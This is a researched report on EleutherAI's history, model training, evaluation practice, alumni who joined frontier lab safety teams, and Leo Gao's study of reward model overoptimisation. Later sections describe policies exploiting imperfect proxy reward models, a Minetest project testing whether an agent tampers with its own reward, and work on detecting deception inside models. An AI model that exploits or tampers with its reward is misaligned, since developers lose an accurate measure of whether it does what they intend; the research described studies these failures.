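# EleutherAI alumni in the safety and interpretability teams of frontier AI labs

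## What was EleutherAI, and what did its volunteers learn there?

EleutherAI is a non-profit research institute that began in July 2020 as a server on the chat platform Discord. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded it to build a public counterpart to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had released that year only through a commercial interface. Over the next two and a half years, volunteers assembled a large text dataset, trained several of the largest language models that anyone could download at the time, and gave away the data, code and models. Some of them later took jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and other frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Most of these labs are closed, meaning they do not publish the weights of their strongest models or their full training methods. EleutherAI did almost everything in public, so there is a fairly good record of what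 its people could do before they left.

A language model is a neural network that reads text as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for every token that could come next. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine how it calculates those probabilities. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. The weights start out random. During pretraining, the model reads hundreds of billions of tokens, and after each batch an algorithm called the optimiser adjusts every weight slightly so that the tokens that came next would have had a higher probability. The loss measures the remaining error as the average of −log *p* over those tokens, where *p* is the probability the model gave each one. As the model processes a text, each layer also computes intermediate numbers called activations, which change with every text while the weights stay the same. Anyone who has the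 weights can run the model and read its activations, whereas a customer of a commercial interface sees only the output.

That difference matters to two fields of research. Alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Mechanistic interpretability explains a network's behaviour by the computations inside it, which requires access to more than its outputs. In *GPT-NeoX-20B*, Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) gave both fields as reasons for releasing a large model. They hoped it would let researchers test, among other things, whether pretraining on human writing makes for a better reward model, which is a model trained to predict human preference so that another model can be optimised against its scores. Gao and Leahy were two of the four people who worked on that part of the paper.

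In a light-hearted retrospective on its first year, EleutherAI (2021) said that safety research had been a primary motivation from the beginning, but also that a few bored people had started the group during the pandemic without expecting to get far.

### What the group built

The idea came up on another Discord server, run by Shawn Presser, during a conversation about a paper that made training very large models look almost feasible. Leahy still had access to Google's TPUs, chips made for machine learning, from an earlier project with GPT-2. The new server was first called LibreAI, but its members soon renamed it EleutherAI, from the Greek word for liberty. Few of them came from machine learning. Most were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers in other subjects, according to *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022), the group's own account of its methods.

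| Release | Public since | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 1 January 2021 | 825 GiB of English text for pretraining |
| GPT-Neo | 21 March 2021 | Two models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters |
| GPT-J | June 2021 | A model with 6 billion parameters |
| LM Evaluation Harness | 2021 | Software for testing language models on many benchmarks |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 9 February 2022 | A model with 20 billion parameters |
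| Pythia | 16 December 2022 | A family of models in graded sizes, for studying training |

The dataset came first because OpenAI had released neither GPT-3's training text nor much detail about it. In *The Pile*, Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) combined 22 sources on the theory that varied text gives a model broader knowledge than web pages alone. Filtered web pages make up only 18% of the mix by weight, biomedical articles 14% and a collection of pirated books 12%. The rest includes physics preprints, court opinions, program code and Ubuntu users' chat logs. The team repeated the sources they thought best, so Wikipedia appears three times in one pass over the data. To test the theory, they trained models of GPT-2's size on the Pile and on two collections of ordinary web text. The Pile models did better on all 22 components and also improved on outside benchmarks. The benchmarks are stronger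 evidence, because a model trained on the Pile ought to do better on the Pile's own components. Much of the work was dull. Laurence Golding, a web developer who had found the server through a Reddit post, spent his first month there scraping and cleaning data.

The group trained GPT-Neo for practice on TPUs, using an obscure and poorly documented library called Mesh TensorFlow, then left the model on a hard drive for months. Ben Wang and Aran Komatsuzaki made GPT-J with a new, simpler codebase while the others waited for hardware. For anything bigger, the group needed GPUs, the graphics processors on which most labs train. A cloud company named CoreWeave promised to provide them the day after the Pile was released. EleutherAI paid no money, but agreed to thank the company prominently, publish the weights and try to make a smaller version that was cheaper to run. A worldwide chip shortage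 then delayed the cluster for most of 2021.

### Fitting 20 billion parameters onto GPUs

A model of this size does not fit on one GPU, and most of the engineering is needed for that reason. In *ZeRO*, a Microsoft paper, Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019) calculated how much memory each part of training uses. With the usual optimiser, Adam, and the usual mixture of 16-bit and 32-bit numbers, each parameter needs 2 bytes for its weight and 2 for its gradient, which the optimiser uses to decide which way to adjust the weight. The optimiser also keeps three 32-bit numbers, which take another 12 bytes: a precise copy of the weight, a running average of its past gradients and a running measure of their variance. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses the total of 16 bytes per parameter.

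Training a model with 20 billion parameters at 16 bytes each takes 320 GB of memory, plus room for the activations, which must be kept until the gradients are computed. CoreWeave supplied Nvidia A100 GPUs with 40 GB each, and the 16-bit weights alone would have filled one.

EleutherAI had 96 of these GPUs, in twelve servers of eight, and Black and colleagues spread one copy of the model over the eight GPUs of a server by combining two methods. Pipeline parallelism split the model's 44 layers into four stages of about eleven, each passing its activations on to the next. Tensor parallelism split each stage across two GPUs. The layers consist mainly of large matrices, and each GPU held half of every matrix in its stage and multiplied the activations by that half. The two GPUs then added up their partial results before the computation moved on.

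The two ways of splitting the model have different drawbacks. Tensor parallelism requires the GPUs to exchange results in every layer, forwards and backwards, so it needs very fast connections. When Rajbhandari and colleagues split a 40-billion-parameter model this way across two servers, the GPUs fell below 5% of their peak speed. This is why the EleutherAI team kept each copy of the model inside one server. Pipeline parallelism needs much less traffic, but the last stage has nothing to do until the first has finished something. Feeding the batch through in small portions reduces this idle time. With the team's 32 portions per step and the simplest possible schedule, a pass takes 35 time slots, and each stage works in 32 of them.

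The twelve servers then used data parallelism, processing different text and averaging their gradients once per step. Splitting 320 GB over eight GPUs would have put 40 GB on each, filling the card and leaving no room for activations. The team therefore used the first stage of ZeRO, the method Rajbhandari and colleagues' paper is named after. It divides the optimiser's 12 bytes per parameter among the twelve copies of the model instead of storing them all on every server. By the same accounting, each GPU then holds 2.5 billion parameters at 5 bytes each, or 12.5 GB.

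EleutherAI invented none of these methods. Its volunteers combined published parts, building their code on libraries from Nvidia and Microsoft, and made them run on a particular cluster. The network connections alone took two weeks of trial and error. The volunteers also adjusted the model to suit the hardware. Each layer of a standard model of this type runs an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and then a feed-forward step, which processes each token separately. GPT-NeoX-20B runs the two steps at the same time and adds their results, so the GPUs need to exchange results only once per layer. The same change had raised speed by 15% in the GPT-J codebase.

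### What went wrong during the run

The team could train the model only once, so they could not search for the best settings at full scale. Instead, they interpolated the learning rate between those of two GPT-3 models and chose some other settings through small experiments. Black and colleagues conceded that the settings were probably no longer optimal and might never have been.

In its second retrospective, which covers July 2021 to the end of 2022, EleutherAI described with some embarrassment how the training run then repeatedly ran out of disk space. A training run saves a checkpoint, a copy of its current state, at regular intervals so that it can resume after a fault. Most teams delete the old ones. The volunteers wanted to keep them all to study how the model had developed, but in the rush to start, nobody had worked out how much space that would take. The published configuration saves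 a checkpoint every 500 steps over 150,000 steps, which makes 300 checkpoints. With 40 GB of weights in each, they take up 12 terabytes before any optimiser state. The team decided that it was safest to leave the run alone and move old checkpoints to slower storage by hand, but they forgot more than once, and each time the disk filled up and the run crashed.

Another slip was in the code. Each layer rescales its input before using it, an operation that engineers call layer normalisation (LN), and the attention and feed-forward steps were meant to share one:

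x + Attn(LN₁(x)) + FF(LN₁(x))

The code gave the feed-forward step its own layer norm, LN₂. By the time anyone noticed, the run was too far along to restart. Small-scale tests suggested that the mistake made no difference to performance, but the team described it in the paper anyway.

They also had to decide when to stop training. The common practice was to show a model its training data only once, but the loss was still falling at the end of the Pile, on held-out text as well, so they began a second pass. EleutherAI put the final count at 400 billion tokens and noted that this happened to match the ratio of data to parameters that DeepMind recommended a few months later in its Chinchilla paper. The step count and batch size in the team's own paper give about 470 billion, so the match may be less close than EleutherAI suggested.

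The most damaging error came after training. Two GPUs had each held half of every matrix, so the model was saved in pieces, or shards, that had to be merged before it could be used on other hardware. The merging code had a bug that made the model worse. The announcement reported scores from the merged version and stated that GPT-NeoX-20B did worse than FairSeq 13B, a smaller model from Meta, on the standard language benchmarks LAMBADA and HellaSwag. The paper followed a week later and used the unmerged weights. People were still asking about the disappointing results at the end of the year. EleutherAI's retrospective treats the whole original claim as false, which goes a little far, because in the corrected figures from Black and colleagues the model beats FairSeq 13B on LAMBADA but remains well behind it on HellaSwag. Across 32 evaluations, it did better than FairSeq 13B on 22 and worse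 on four, and six were too close to call.

Incidents like these are the best evidence of what the volunteers learned, better than the warm testimonials in the two retrospectives, because they show people finding faults that produce no error message. A wrong layer normalisation or a bad merge may only make a model slightly worse than it should be.

The experience was not evenly spread, though, and being at EleutherAI did not necessarily mean running a cluster. Black and colleagues listed who did what. Black was the lead developer and Stella Biderman the lead scientist and project manager; they built the training infrastructure with Eric Hallahan, Quentin Anthony and Samuel Weinbach. The list puts Gao under evaluation, the tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens) and the implications for alignment, but not under infrastructure or scaling. He was also first author on the Pile and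 the Evaluation Harness.

### Learning how to score a model

The Evaluation Harness grew out of the need to compare the group's models with GPT-3, and it taught its makers to distrust benchmark scores. For a multiple-choice question *x* and a possible answer *a* made up of tokens *a*₁ to *a*ₘ, the software adds up the log probabilities that the model gives to each token in turn,

log P(a | x) = Σᵢ log p(aᵢ | x, a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁),

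and counts the answer with the highest total as the model's choice. Every additional token makes the sum more negative, so short answers have an advantage. The harness therefore also offers a score that divides the total by the answer's length in bytes.

Evaluators can score MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge in 57 subjects, by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to the letters A to D, which is the official method, or to the answers written out in full. EleutherAI reported that scoring full answers raised performance about as much as a 26-fold increase in model size, from 6.7 billion to 175 billion parameters.

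The retrospective gives no scores for this, and later measurements on MMLU itself show a smaller effect. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-NeoX-20B, with no worked examples in the prompt, scored 24.5% with letters and 27.6% with full answers, where guessing yields 25%. The gap was much larger on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. The model scored 72.4% when the prompt contained only the question and the software compared full answers, but 26.5% when the prompt listed the options and the software compared letters. Evidently the model could answer many of the questions but could not handle the lettered format.

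There is also no single correct format. On the harder half of the same benchmark, Mistral-7B, a later model, rose from 50.1% with full answers to 72.4% with letters, while GPT-NeoX-20B fell from 38.0% to 26.6%. The gap between the two models is 12 points with full answers and 46 with letters. Biderman and colleagues concluded that if the letter format had been the norm in 2021, they might well have decided that the Pile was garbage and spent months debugging the wrong thing.

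Comparisons of loss have a similar trap, since two models may cut the same text into different numbers of tokens. Gao and colleagues avoided it by reporting bits per byte. If ℓ is the loss per token, *L*ₜ the number of tokens and *L*ᵦ the number of bytes,

bits per byte = (Lₜ / Lᵦ) × ℓ / ln 2.

GPT-2's tokeniser produces about 0.293 tokens per byte on the Pile, so a loss of 2 nats per token equals 0.85 bits per byte. Biderman and colleagues credit the Pile paper with popularising bits per byte as a measure, and they name DeepMind's Chinchilla paper among those that adopted it. They are judging their own group's influence, but if they are right, a practice from EleutherAI's Discord server had reached a frontier lab by 2022 through a publication rather than a hire.

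### Working in public

Anyone could join the server, and there was no formal membership. All channels were open except a few for administration. According to Phang and colleagues, a project usually began when somebody had an idea, often after reading a new paper, and ran a first experiment alone. Others then joined, and if the project looked promising, it got its own channel and a share of the group's computing power. Newcomers could read a project's whole history, including the failed attempts that academic papers leave out. Phang and colleagues reported that people with little background in computer science and none in research had become core contributors within weeks, but they called this evidence anecdotal, and they were insiders arguing for their own method.

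EleutherAI's training runs were also open. The team logged GPT-NeoX-20B on Weights & Biases, a service that plots a run's progress, and left the page public without telling anyone, to see who would notice. An anonymous 4chan user noticed first, but everyone else on the forum ignored them. More than a week later, on 18 November 2021, 4chan users found the page again, and people started to ask about the model.

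Nobody at EleutherAI received a salary, and volunteers who had signed up with enthusiasm drifted away or delivered late. Outsiders could take an idea from a channel and publish it first, a risk that Phang and colleagues accepted as part of working in the open. They also admitted that the group could not screen every conversation on an open server for dangerous information, though it did consider the risks of its major releases.

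Reading groups ran alongside the projects. One worked through a modified version of an introductory alignment course by the researcher Richard Ngo. The interpretability group, which EleutherAI considered the most notable, looked for new papers and invited their authors to present them. Some members first encountered AI safety through EleutherAI. Shivanshu Purohit, who had joined because he was annoyed at not getting access to GPT-3, wrote in 2021 that the server had made him think about AI safety for the first time. The server also put volunteers in touch with established researchers, including some at the labs. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, commented on a draft of the GPT-NeoX-20B paper.

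The server went quiet in the spring and summer of 2022, after several of its leaders had left for other employers. By the end of that year, GPT-NeoX-20B had slipped from first place among freely available models to a tie for sixth, and the largest of its rivals was as big as GPT-3. EleutherAI never trained a model of that size and no longer saw a need to. Biderman, who had stayed, used the opportunity to return to the question that had led the team to save so many checkpoints. The team had offered the ones from GPT-NeoX-20B to anyone who asked, but had received no serious requests.

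Pythia, which she developed with Purohit and Hailey Schoelkopf, suited the purpose better. It is a series of models with the same architecture, trained on the same data in the same order, so researchers can compare models of different sizes without differences in training text affecting the results. They can also follow each model through its training. EleutherAI gave the range as 19 million to 13 billion parameters, but the labels used later, such as those in *Hidden Holes* (2024), run from 70 million to 12 billion. *Pythia* (2023), the accompanying paper, uses the models to study gender bias, the memorisation of training text, and the effect of how often a term appears in the data. Two papers had cited the models within a week of their release. EleutherAI became a non-profit institute in early 2023 and now lists 15 full- and part-time staff, who still do most of their work on the public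 server.

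## Who moved to frontier labs, and why did they leave?

EleutherAI had no formal membership, so this section defines an alumnus as someone who did documented work on an EleutherAI project and later joined a safety, alignment or interpretability team at a frontier lab. The evidence must come from the person, the employer, EleutherAI or the affiliation on a paper. The definition excludes people who only chatted on the server and those who took other kinds of jobs at frontier labs.

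Two people can be shown to meet this rule: Leo Gao, who went to OpenAI, and Hoagy Cunningham, who went to Anthropic.

EleutherAI reported Gao's move to OpenAI in the April to July 2022 chapter of its second retrospective. He joined to continue his existing alignment research agenda. DBLP, a computer science bibliography, lists two of his papers from October 2022: EleutherAI's account of how it did research in public, and a paper on reward models that he wrote with John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI.

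According to the same chapter, Ben Wang joined OpenAI to work on language models. Wang had made GPT-J with Aran Komatsuzaki and was an author of GPT-NeoX-20B, so he had at least as much experience training large models as Gao. He does not meet the rule because EleutherAI described his new job as language model research and Gao's as alignment. A lab needs much the same engineering skills to build a stronger model as to study one, and a background at EleutherAI did not by itself lead people into safety work.

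Cunningham's connection with the group was looser. In June 2023 he opened a thread on the server for a project on sparse autoencoders, networks that split a model's activations into parts that people may be able to recognise. He listed EleutherAI as an affiliation on the resulting paper, and by May 2024 he was a co-author on the Anthropic interpretability team's work on the same method.

| Person | Work at EleutherAI | Lab and field | Date of move | Source | Position in late 2026 |
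|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leo Gao | Co-founder; first author on the Pile and the Evaluation Harness | OpenAI, alignment | 2022 | EleutherAI; DBLP | Still in interpretability; employer unconfirmed |
| Hoagy Cunningham | Sparse autoencoder project | Anthropic, interpretability | By May 2024 | Affiliations and author lists of his papers | Unconfirmed |
| Ben Wang (contrast case) | GPT-J; GPT-NeoX-20B | OpenAI, language models | 2022 | EleutherAI | Unconfirmed |

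Alumni's current positions are hard to establish, partly because OpenAI keeps reorganising its safety research. The Next Web reported in 2026 that the company had disbanded three safety teams in less than two years. OpenAI disbanded Superalignment, which it had announced in 2023 to work on aligning AI systems more capable than people, in May 2024. It disbanded the AGI Readiness team that October and the Mission Alignment team in February 2026. A team affiliation from 2022 or 2023 is therefore weak evidence of where someone works today.

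Gao, at least, remains active in the field. In October 2026, researchers were arguing over a claim that neural networks are much easier to understand than most of them had believed. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted a post that listed Gao among the interpretability researchers who thought the work behind the claim was merely fine. The quoted post did not mention his employer.

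The true number of alumni is probably higher than two. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025) reports that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had poached EleutherAI employees, but it does not give their names or teams.

The ACL Anthology's page *Leo Gao* lists 17 authors for GPT-NeoX-20B. Gao and Wang went to OpenAI, Leahy and Black founded Conjecture, and Biderman and Quentin Anthony still work for EleutherAI. An author list doesn't show where the other eleven went next.

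Hailey Schoelkopf co-led the Pythia project and helped maintain the Evaluation Harness. She has probably left EleutherAI. Its *Staff* page no longer lists her, and although her own website still describes her as a research scientist there, the site's latest news item dates from August 2024. Neither page names a new employer.

### Why people left

EleutherAI recorded what Gao and Wang went to OpenAI to do, but not why they preferred to do it there. People who stayed or started their own organisations gave fuller explanations, but these are better evidence of why EleutherAI lost people in general than of why any one person chose a frontier lab.

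The most basic problem was time. When EleutherAI announced its plans for a non-profit institute in early 2023, it said its biggest obstacle was that most contributors could not do cutting-edge research on top of a forty-hour job. Volunteers were also hard to manage, and EleutherAI's retrospective compares running the group to herding very clever cats. They could start a project easily, but finishing one involved a lot of tedious work, and Leahy found that nobody could make unpaid people do it.

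Biderman eventually agreed with Leahy that the group was too chaotic. She also thought money was a problem, because EleutherAI was teaching people skills that paid hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and then asking them to work for nothing.

Schoelkopf's career shows how quickly someone could acquire those skills. According to her résumé (Schoelkopf, 2024), she started at EleutherAI in September 2022, while still an undergraduate at Yale. The Pythia models came out that December, and she trained them on up to 256 accelerators (GPUs or similar chips), which few students had the chance to do.

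EleutherAI continued to lose people to AI companies after it began paying salaries. In February 2025, about two years after the institute started paying people, The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that those hired away by companies saw their pay triple or quadruple. The article gives no source for the figure, but it appears beside a quotation from Biderman, who may be the source. With an annual budget of under $3 million, the institute could not have matched such offers for more than a few people.

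Access to computing power is also a plausible reason, but the evidence is indirect. In her 2023 statement to a US Senate forum, *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, Biderman complained that most of the country's funding and resources for AI were going to a few companies that had stopped sharing their research. She wrote that no American academic institution had trained a language model with 20 billion parameters or more, while five in France, China and the United Arab Emirates had. She was asking for public money, so she had good reason to stress the shortage.

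EleutherAI had a fairly large supply of computing power for an organisation of its size. It shared a major grant on the US government's largest supercomputer with a Canadian institute and a German non-profit. Computing power was one reason Nora Belrose, who now leads its interpretability research, joined in 2022. She said that the group's computing power and volunteers let her do work she could not have done otherwise.

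EleutherAI could not give researchers access to the weights of the strongest closed models. A researcher who wanted to study their internals had to work for the company that owned them, or at least have its permission. This may well have drawn some people to the labs, especially after EleutherAI stopped trying to train the largest open models. But EleutherAI did not give it as the reason for anyone's departure, and Leahy did not mention it when he explained his own.

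The best-documented motive is concern about alignment. *Alignment Research @ EleutherAI* (Huebner, 2023), which EleutherAI also published on its own blog, describes how this concern grew within the group. According to Curtis Huebner, then the institute's head of alignment, many core members considered alignment important from the start but mainly discussed it on the server in their spare moments while working on other projects. The discussion grew from one channel to many, and reading groups followed. Eventually alignment became the central concern for much of the leadership, and all the earlier founders left to work on it full-time at Conjecture or OpenAI.

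This does not fully match the group's first retrospective, which called safety research a primary motivation from the beginning. If Huebner is right, EleutherAI turned people towards alignment, but if the retrospective is right, it may mostly have attracted people who already cared. There is some evidence for each account. Shivanshu Purohit first thought about AI safety because of the server. Gao had a research agenda before he joined OpenAI, though he may have developed it at EleutherAI.

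Leahy's farewell message, which EleutherAI published with the announcement of the institute, combines the two. He wrote that he was leaving because AI was advancing rapidly and the alignment problem was still far from solved. He also thanked EleutherAI for the skills and friendships that allowed him to take the next step. The message is a first-hand statement that work on large models had prepared him for alignment research, though farewell messages tend to be generous.

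### People who went elsewhere, or stayed

Leahy and Black launched Conjecture in March 2022 instead of joining a frontier lab. They started with a third founder and five employees, and had 18 full-time staff by the end of the year. Conjecture's early research was largely in mechanistic interpretability. One topic was polysemanticity, the tendency of a single neuron to respond to several apparently unrelated things, which makes a network hard to interpret.

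EleutherAI joked that Leahy wanted an organisation in which he could legally force people to cover the walls with pictures of geese and to keep dangerous information to themselves, and the part about information was serious. EleutherAI worked in public by default, according to Phang and colleagues, though it had never held that everything should be released. Conjecture reversed this default, and its policy was to keep findings internal until staff had judged them safe to publish. Leahy thus gave up EleutherAI's open way of working, and people who left over alignment could do so, as he did, without joining any of the companies that EleutherAI had set out to counter.

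Louis Castricato, another EleutherAI member, worked in the open and outside any frontier lab on a technique that OpenAI used for alignment. He founded CarperAI in 2022 because he saw nobody building open versions of models like OpenAI's InstructGPT. OpenAI had trained these by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and developers use those comparisons to build a reward model, then train the original model to score well with it. CarperAI wanted every university and company lab to be able to use RLHF. Within about eight months it had 13 full-time staff and more than 40 volunteers and had released two software libraries.

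By the summer of 2022, Biderman had received offers from several companies that built language models. She turned them down because she did not think it would be right to stop working on open-source AI. Her Senate statement gives some idea of why this mattered to her. Outsiders can search an open model's training data for their own writing or trace a bias to its source, but with a closed model they depend on what the company allows.

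Biderman's main example was Minerva, a model for mathematics that Google developed in 2022 and did not let mathematicians use. Google and several academics then built a second model, Baldur, on top of it. She wrote that the academics lost access to Baldur when the project ended. EleutherAI and its collaborators responded by building and releasing their own mathematical models, and Schoelkopf led much of the large-scale training. The example explains why a job at a closed lab would have meant more to Biderman than a change of salary, but it is one-sided, since she did not discuss what a company might gain or prevent by withholding a model.

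According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, she later turned down a prominent venture capitalist who promised to raise $100 million for EleutherAI, more than thirty times its annual budget, if it gave up its non-profit status. "If making a lot of money was my goal, that would be easy," she told the newspaper.

Belrose's reasons for choosing EleutherAI were closer to Biderman's than to Leahy's. At the end of 2022, she wrote that too many people concerned about alignment believed open models and openly published results were bad for the world, because they might speed up AI development or help the wrong people. She understood the argument but strongly disagreed. She thought EleutherAI was by far the most transparent organisation working on interpretability and alignment, and important for that reason. People who shared her priorities could still disagree about where to work, largely because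 they disagreed about openness.

### What the departures did to EleutherAI

After the release of GPT-NeoX-20B in February 2022, EleutherAI's server was quiet for so long that members sometimes wondered whether the group was over. In its retrospective, EleutherAI dates this "identity crisis" to April to July 2022 and says it happened because former leaders had left for new jobs and the remaining active members were spending most of their time on projects run by other organisations. People wanted to be where things were happening, so they went elsewhere, which left the server even quieter. The only major project that EleutherAI led during those months was the paper on VQGAN-CLIP, an image generator its members had developed more than a year earlier.

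Frontier labs accounted for only some of the departures. Gao and Wang went to OpenAI, but Leahy, Black and Castricato started their own organisations, and Tanishq Abraham founded a medical AI group. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, hired most of the members with experience in generating images from text. Biderman became heavily involved in BigScience, an international project to build an open language model. Her absence eventually benefited EleutherAI, because she met Schoelkopf and other future contributors through BigScience.

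Research suffered when people left or became busy. Early in 2022, Biderman, Igor Ostrovsky and a blogger known as nostalgebraist developed the tuned lens, a method for finding which next word a model would predict at each stage of its computation. Ostrovsky then started a company, the others were busy, and the project sat unfinished until Belrose picked it up. At first her only task was to finish the original idea, but it grew into several projects, including one on detecting signs of deception inside a model.

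The departures most affected EleutherAI's alignment research outside interpretability. So many of the people doing that research had left for Conjecture and OpenAI that EleutherAI no longer considered itself well placed to continue it. The reading groups and discussions went on, and Gao kept contributing to them from his new job, though he no longer worked on EleutherAI's projects.

Biderman spent the summer of 2022 planning EleutherAI's recovery. She thought people came to the server to be near those doing research, even though many never joined a project themselves, so she first needed to get research happening there again. She opened a channel for Pythia and persuaded Komatsuzaki and Katherine Crowson, who worked on image generation, to run their own projects on the server. She also helped contributors find funding to work for EleutherAI part-time. Stability AI, which had hired away much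 of the group's image-generation talent, provided critical support. By the end of the year, nearly a dozen people were writing papers on interpretability.

EleutherAI formed its non-profit institute in early 2023 and announced that more than twenty of its regular contributors were now working full-time on research. Biderman ran the institute with Huebner and Purohit. Leahy had resigned as a leader but joined the board. The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization* lists Stability AI, CoreWeave, Hugging Face and former GitHub chief executive Nat Friedman among the funders.

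With a paid staff, the institute could choose its research more deliberately. Huebner wanted projects that EleutherAI was better equipped to do than anyone else, or that other researchers were neglecting. Interpretability met the first criterion because the group had large models it could inspect and people who knew how to run them. Huebner also planned to rebuild some of the lost alignment work. One project modified Minetest, an open-source game engine similar to Minecraft, to test whether an AI agent would learn to tamper with its own reward instead of doing its task.

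The largest known grant also went to interpretability. Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded largely by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, recommended $2,642,273 over four years for Belrose to do research and hire others to help her. That averages about $660,000 a year, more than a fifth of the annual budget that The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported, but the team it pays for is small. EleutherAI's staff page lists Belrose and two colleagues.

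## How was experience with large training runs used in OpenAI's alignment research?

The fullest record is Leo Gao's, and some of its ideas predate his job at OpenAI. On 2 June 2021, while EleutherAI was still waiting for its GPUs, he posted *Thoughts on the Alignment Implications of Scaling Language Models* (leogao, 2021) on LessWrong, a forum popular with alignment researchers. He wrote that EleutherAI's members had picked up intuitions about large models that others in alignment might lack, and that he wanted to share them.

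Much of the essay is about scaling laws, fitted formulas that predict how a result changes with model size, data or computing power. OpenAI had published the best-known ones for language models in 2020. Gao pointed out that the loss curve must flatten somewhere, because it would otherwise reach zero and nobody can predict human writing perfectly. If it flattened only after a model had learned everything that text can teach, he expected little warning of sudden gains in ability. The model might spend most of its training on things like the names of towns and then improve quickly at reasoning, with no visible change in the loss trend.

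Gao also discussed how to make such a model safe. A model that predicts human writing well may have learned a good deal about human values, so researchers might be able to extract a reward model from it. They could train it further on an imperfect proxy for the intended reward and hope that it would settle on the better concept it had already learned. Gao took this idea from another forum post and gave it about a 10% chance. He doubted that the extracted reward model would stay reliable once researchers optimised another system against it. He also noted that picking the best of *n* samples is itself a form of optimisation, and that its strength grows roughly with log *n*.

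### How far can a reward model be trusted?

Gao's first major paper at OpenAI measured the problem behind that doubt. A reward model only imitates human judgement, and a system trained hard enough to score well on it will exploit its mistakes. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Researchers had often seen the effect but had not measured it carefully, because that would take a very large number of human judgements.

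Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense by replacing the human labellers with a model. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters from OpenAI's InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the ground truth. This "gold" model compared 100,000 pairs of answers. The team trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a language model, called the policy, against one of the proxies and measured how the policy's gold score changed.

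They used two methods of optimisation. In best-of-*n* sampling, the policy writes *n* answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores drive changes to the policy's weights. To measure how far either method had moved the policy, the team used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For answers *y* from the optimised policy π, with π₀ as the starting policy,

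KL = average of [log π(y) − log π₀(y)].

At a KL of 4, the optimised policy typically gives its answers about *e*⁴, or 55, times the probability that the starting policy gave them. For best-of-*n*, no measurement is necessary, since KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. For small changes, KL grows with the square of the change, so Gao and his co-authors worked with its square root, *d*. They fitted these formulas to the gold score *R*, setting the starting policy's average to zero:

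best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α measures the benefit of optimising, and β measures the damage from overdoing it. If α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-*n*, the gold score peaks at *d* = α/(2β) = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 147 answers.

| Answers to choose from | Distance *d* | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
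| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

Best-of-*n* reaches 90% of its possible gain with sixteen answers, but with 24 million it does no better than the starting policy. Its gain always falls to zero at twice the distance where it peaks. With the reinforcement learning formula, this happens at *e* (about 2.7) times the peak distance, because log *d* grows more slowly than *d*. Reinforcement learning also takes far more KL to achieve the same improvement, so a given KL represents different amounts of optimisation under the two methods.

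The evidence for the best-of-*n* formula is unusually good because the team chose it after seeing results only up to *n* = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to *n* = 60,000 and found that the curve continued as predicted. The formula for reinforcement learning was not tested this way. It also has an infinite slope at zero, so it cannot be right for very small changes. The team tried alternatives without this fault, but one extrapolated much worse and another needed an extra coefficient.

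The coefficients changed smoothly with the proxy's size. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the policy could be optimized further before its gold score fell, and for reinforcement learning the team could use the same α for every size. More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Training a proxy four times on the same 2,000 comparisons brought almost no improvement, while training it on 8,000 different ones clearly helped.

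Two results were less expected. Of the two policy sizes tested, the one with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than the one with 1.2 billion because it started from a higher score. But it did not exploit the proxy any more, and both policies' gold scores peaked at nearly the same distance from their starting points. The team also found that the KL penalty, a common safeguard that discourages the policy from moving away from its starting point, improved the gold score no more than stopping early would have, though they warned that this could depend on their settings.

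Gao and colleagues tried to explain why the curve turns down at all. If the proxy's score were the true reward *X* plus independent random noise *Z*, then under simple assumptions each extra point on the proxy would raise the expected true reward by

Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If there is as much noise as signal, the gain is half a point. Noise of this kind can shrink the gain but never turn it into a loss, so it cannot explain the fall. The authors mainly attributed the fall to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better, which is true only up to a certain length.

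A possible remedy is to collect fresh human judgements and train a new reward model *k* times along the way. The formula predicts that this would add a gain of β*d* log *k*, assuming that α and β stay the same each time, which the team did not test.

One example in the paper shows both the problem and a weakness of the method. The policy had to say what is full of holes but still holds water. From ten answers, the proxy picked "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. From a hundred it picked a tornado, which scored −0.34, and from 30,000 it picked a pothole, which scored 0.55, higher than the sponge. Scores on individual questions are noisier than the averages behind the curves, but the gold model was evidently an imperfect judge. The paper names the gap between its labels and what people actually want as the study's main limitation, and warns that the curves might not hold for a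 system that can deliberately manipulate its reward model.

Later research has mostly supported the 2022 formulas. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train a policy directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning also fitted results from these methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. Correcting for answer length did not fix the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

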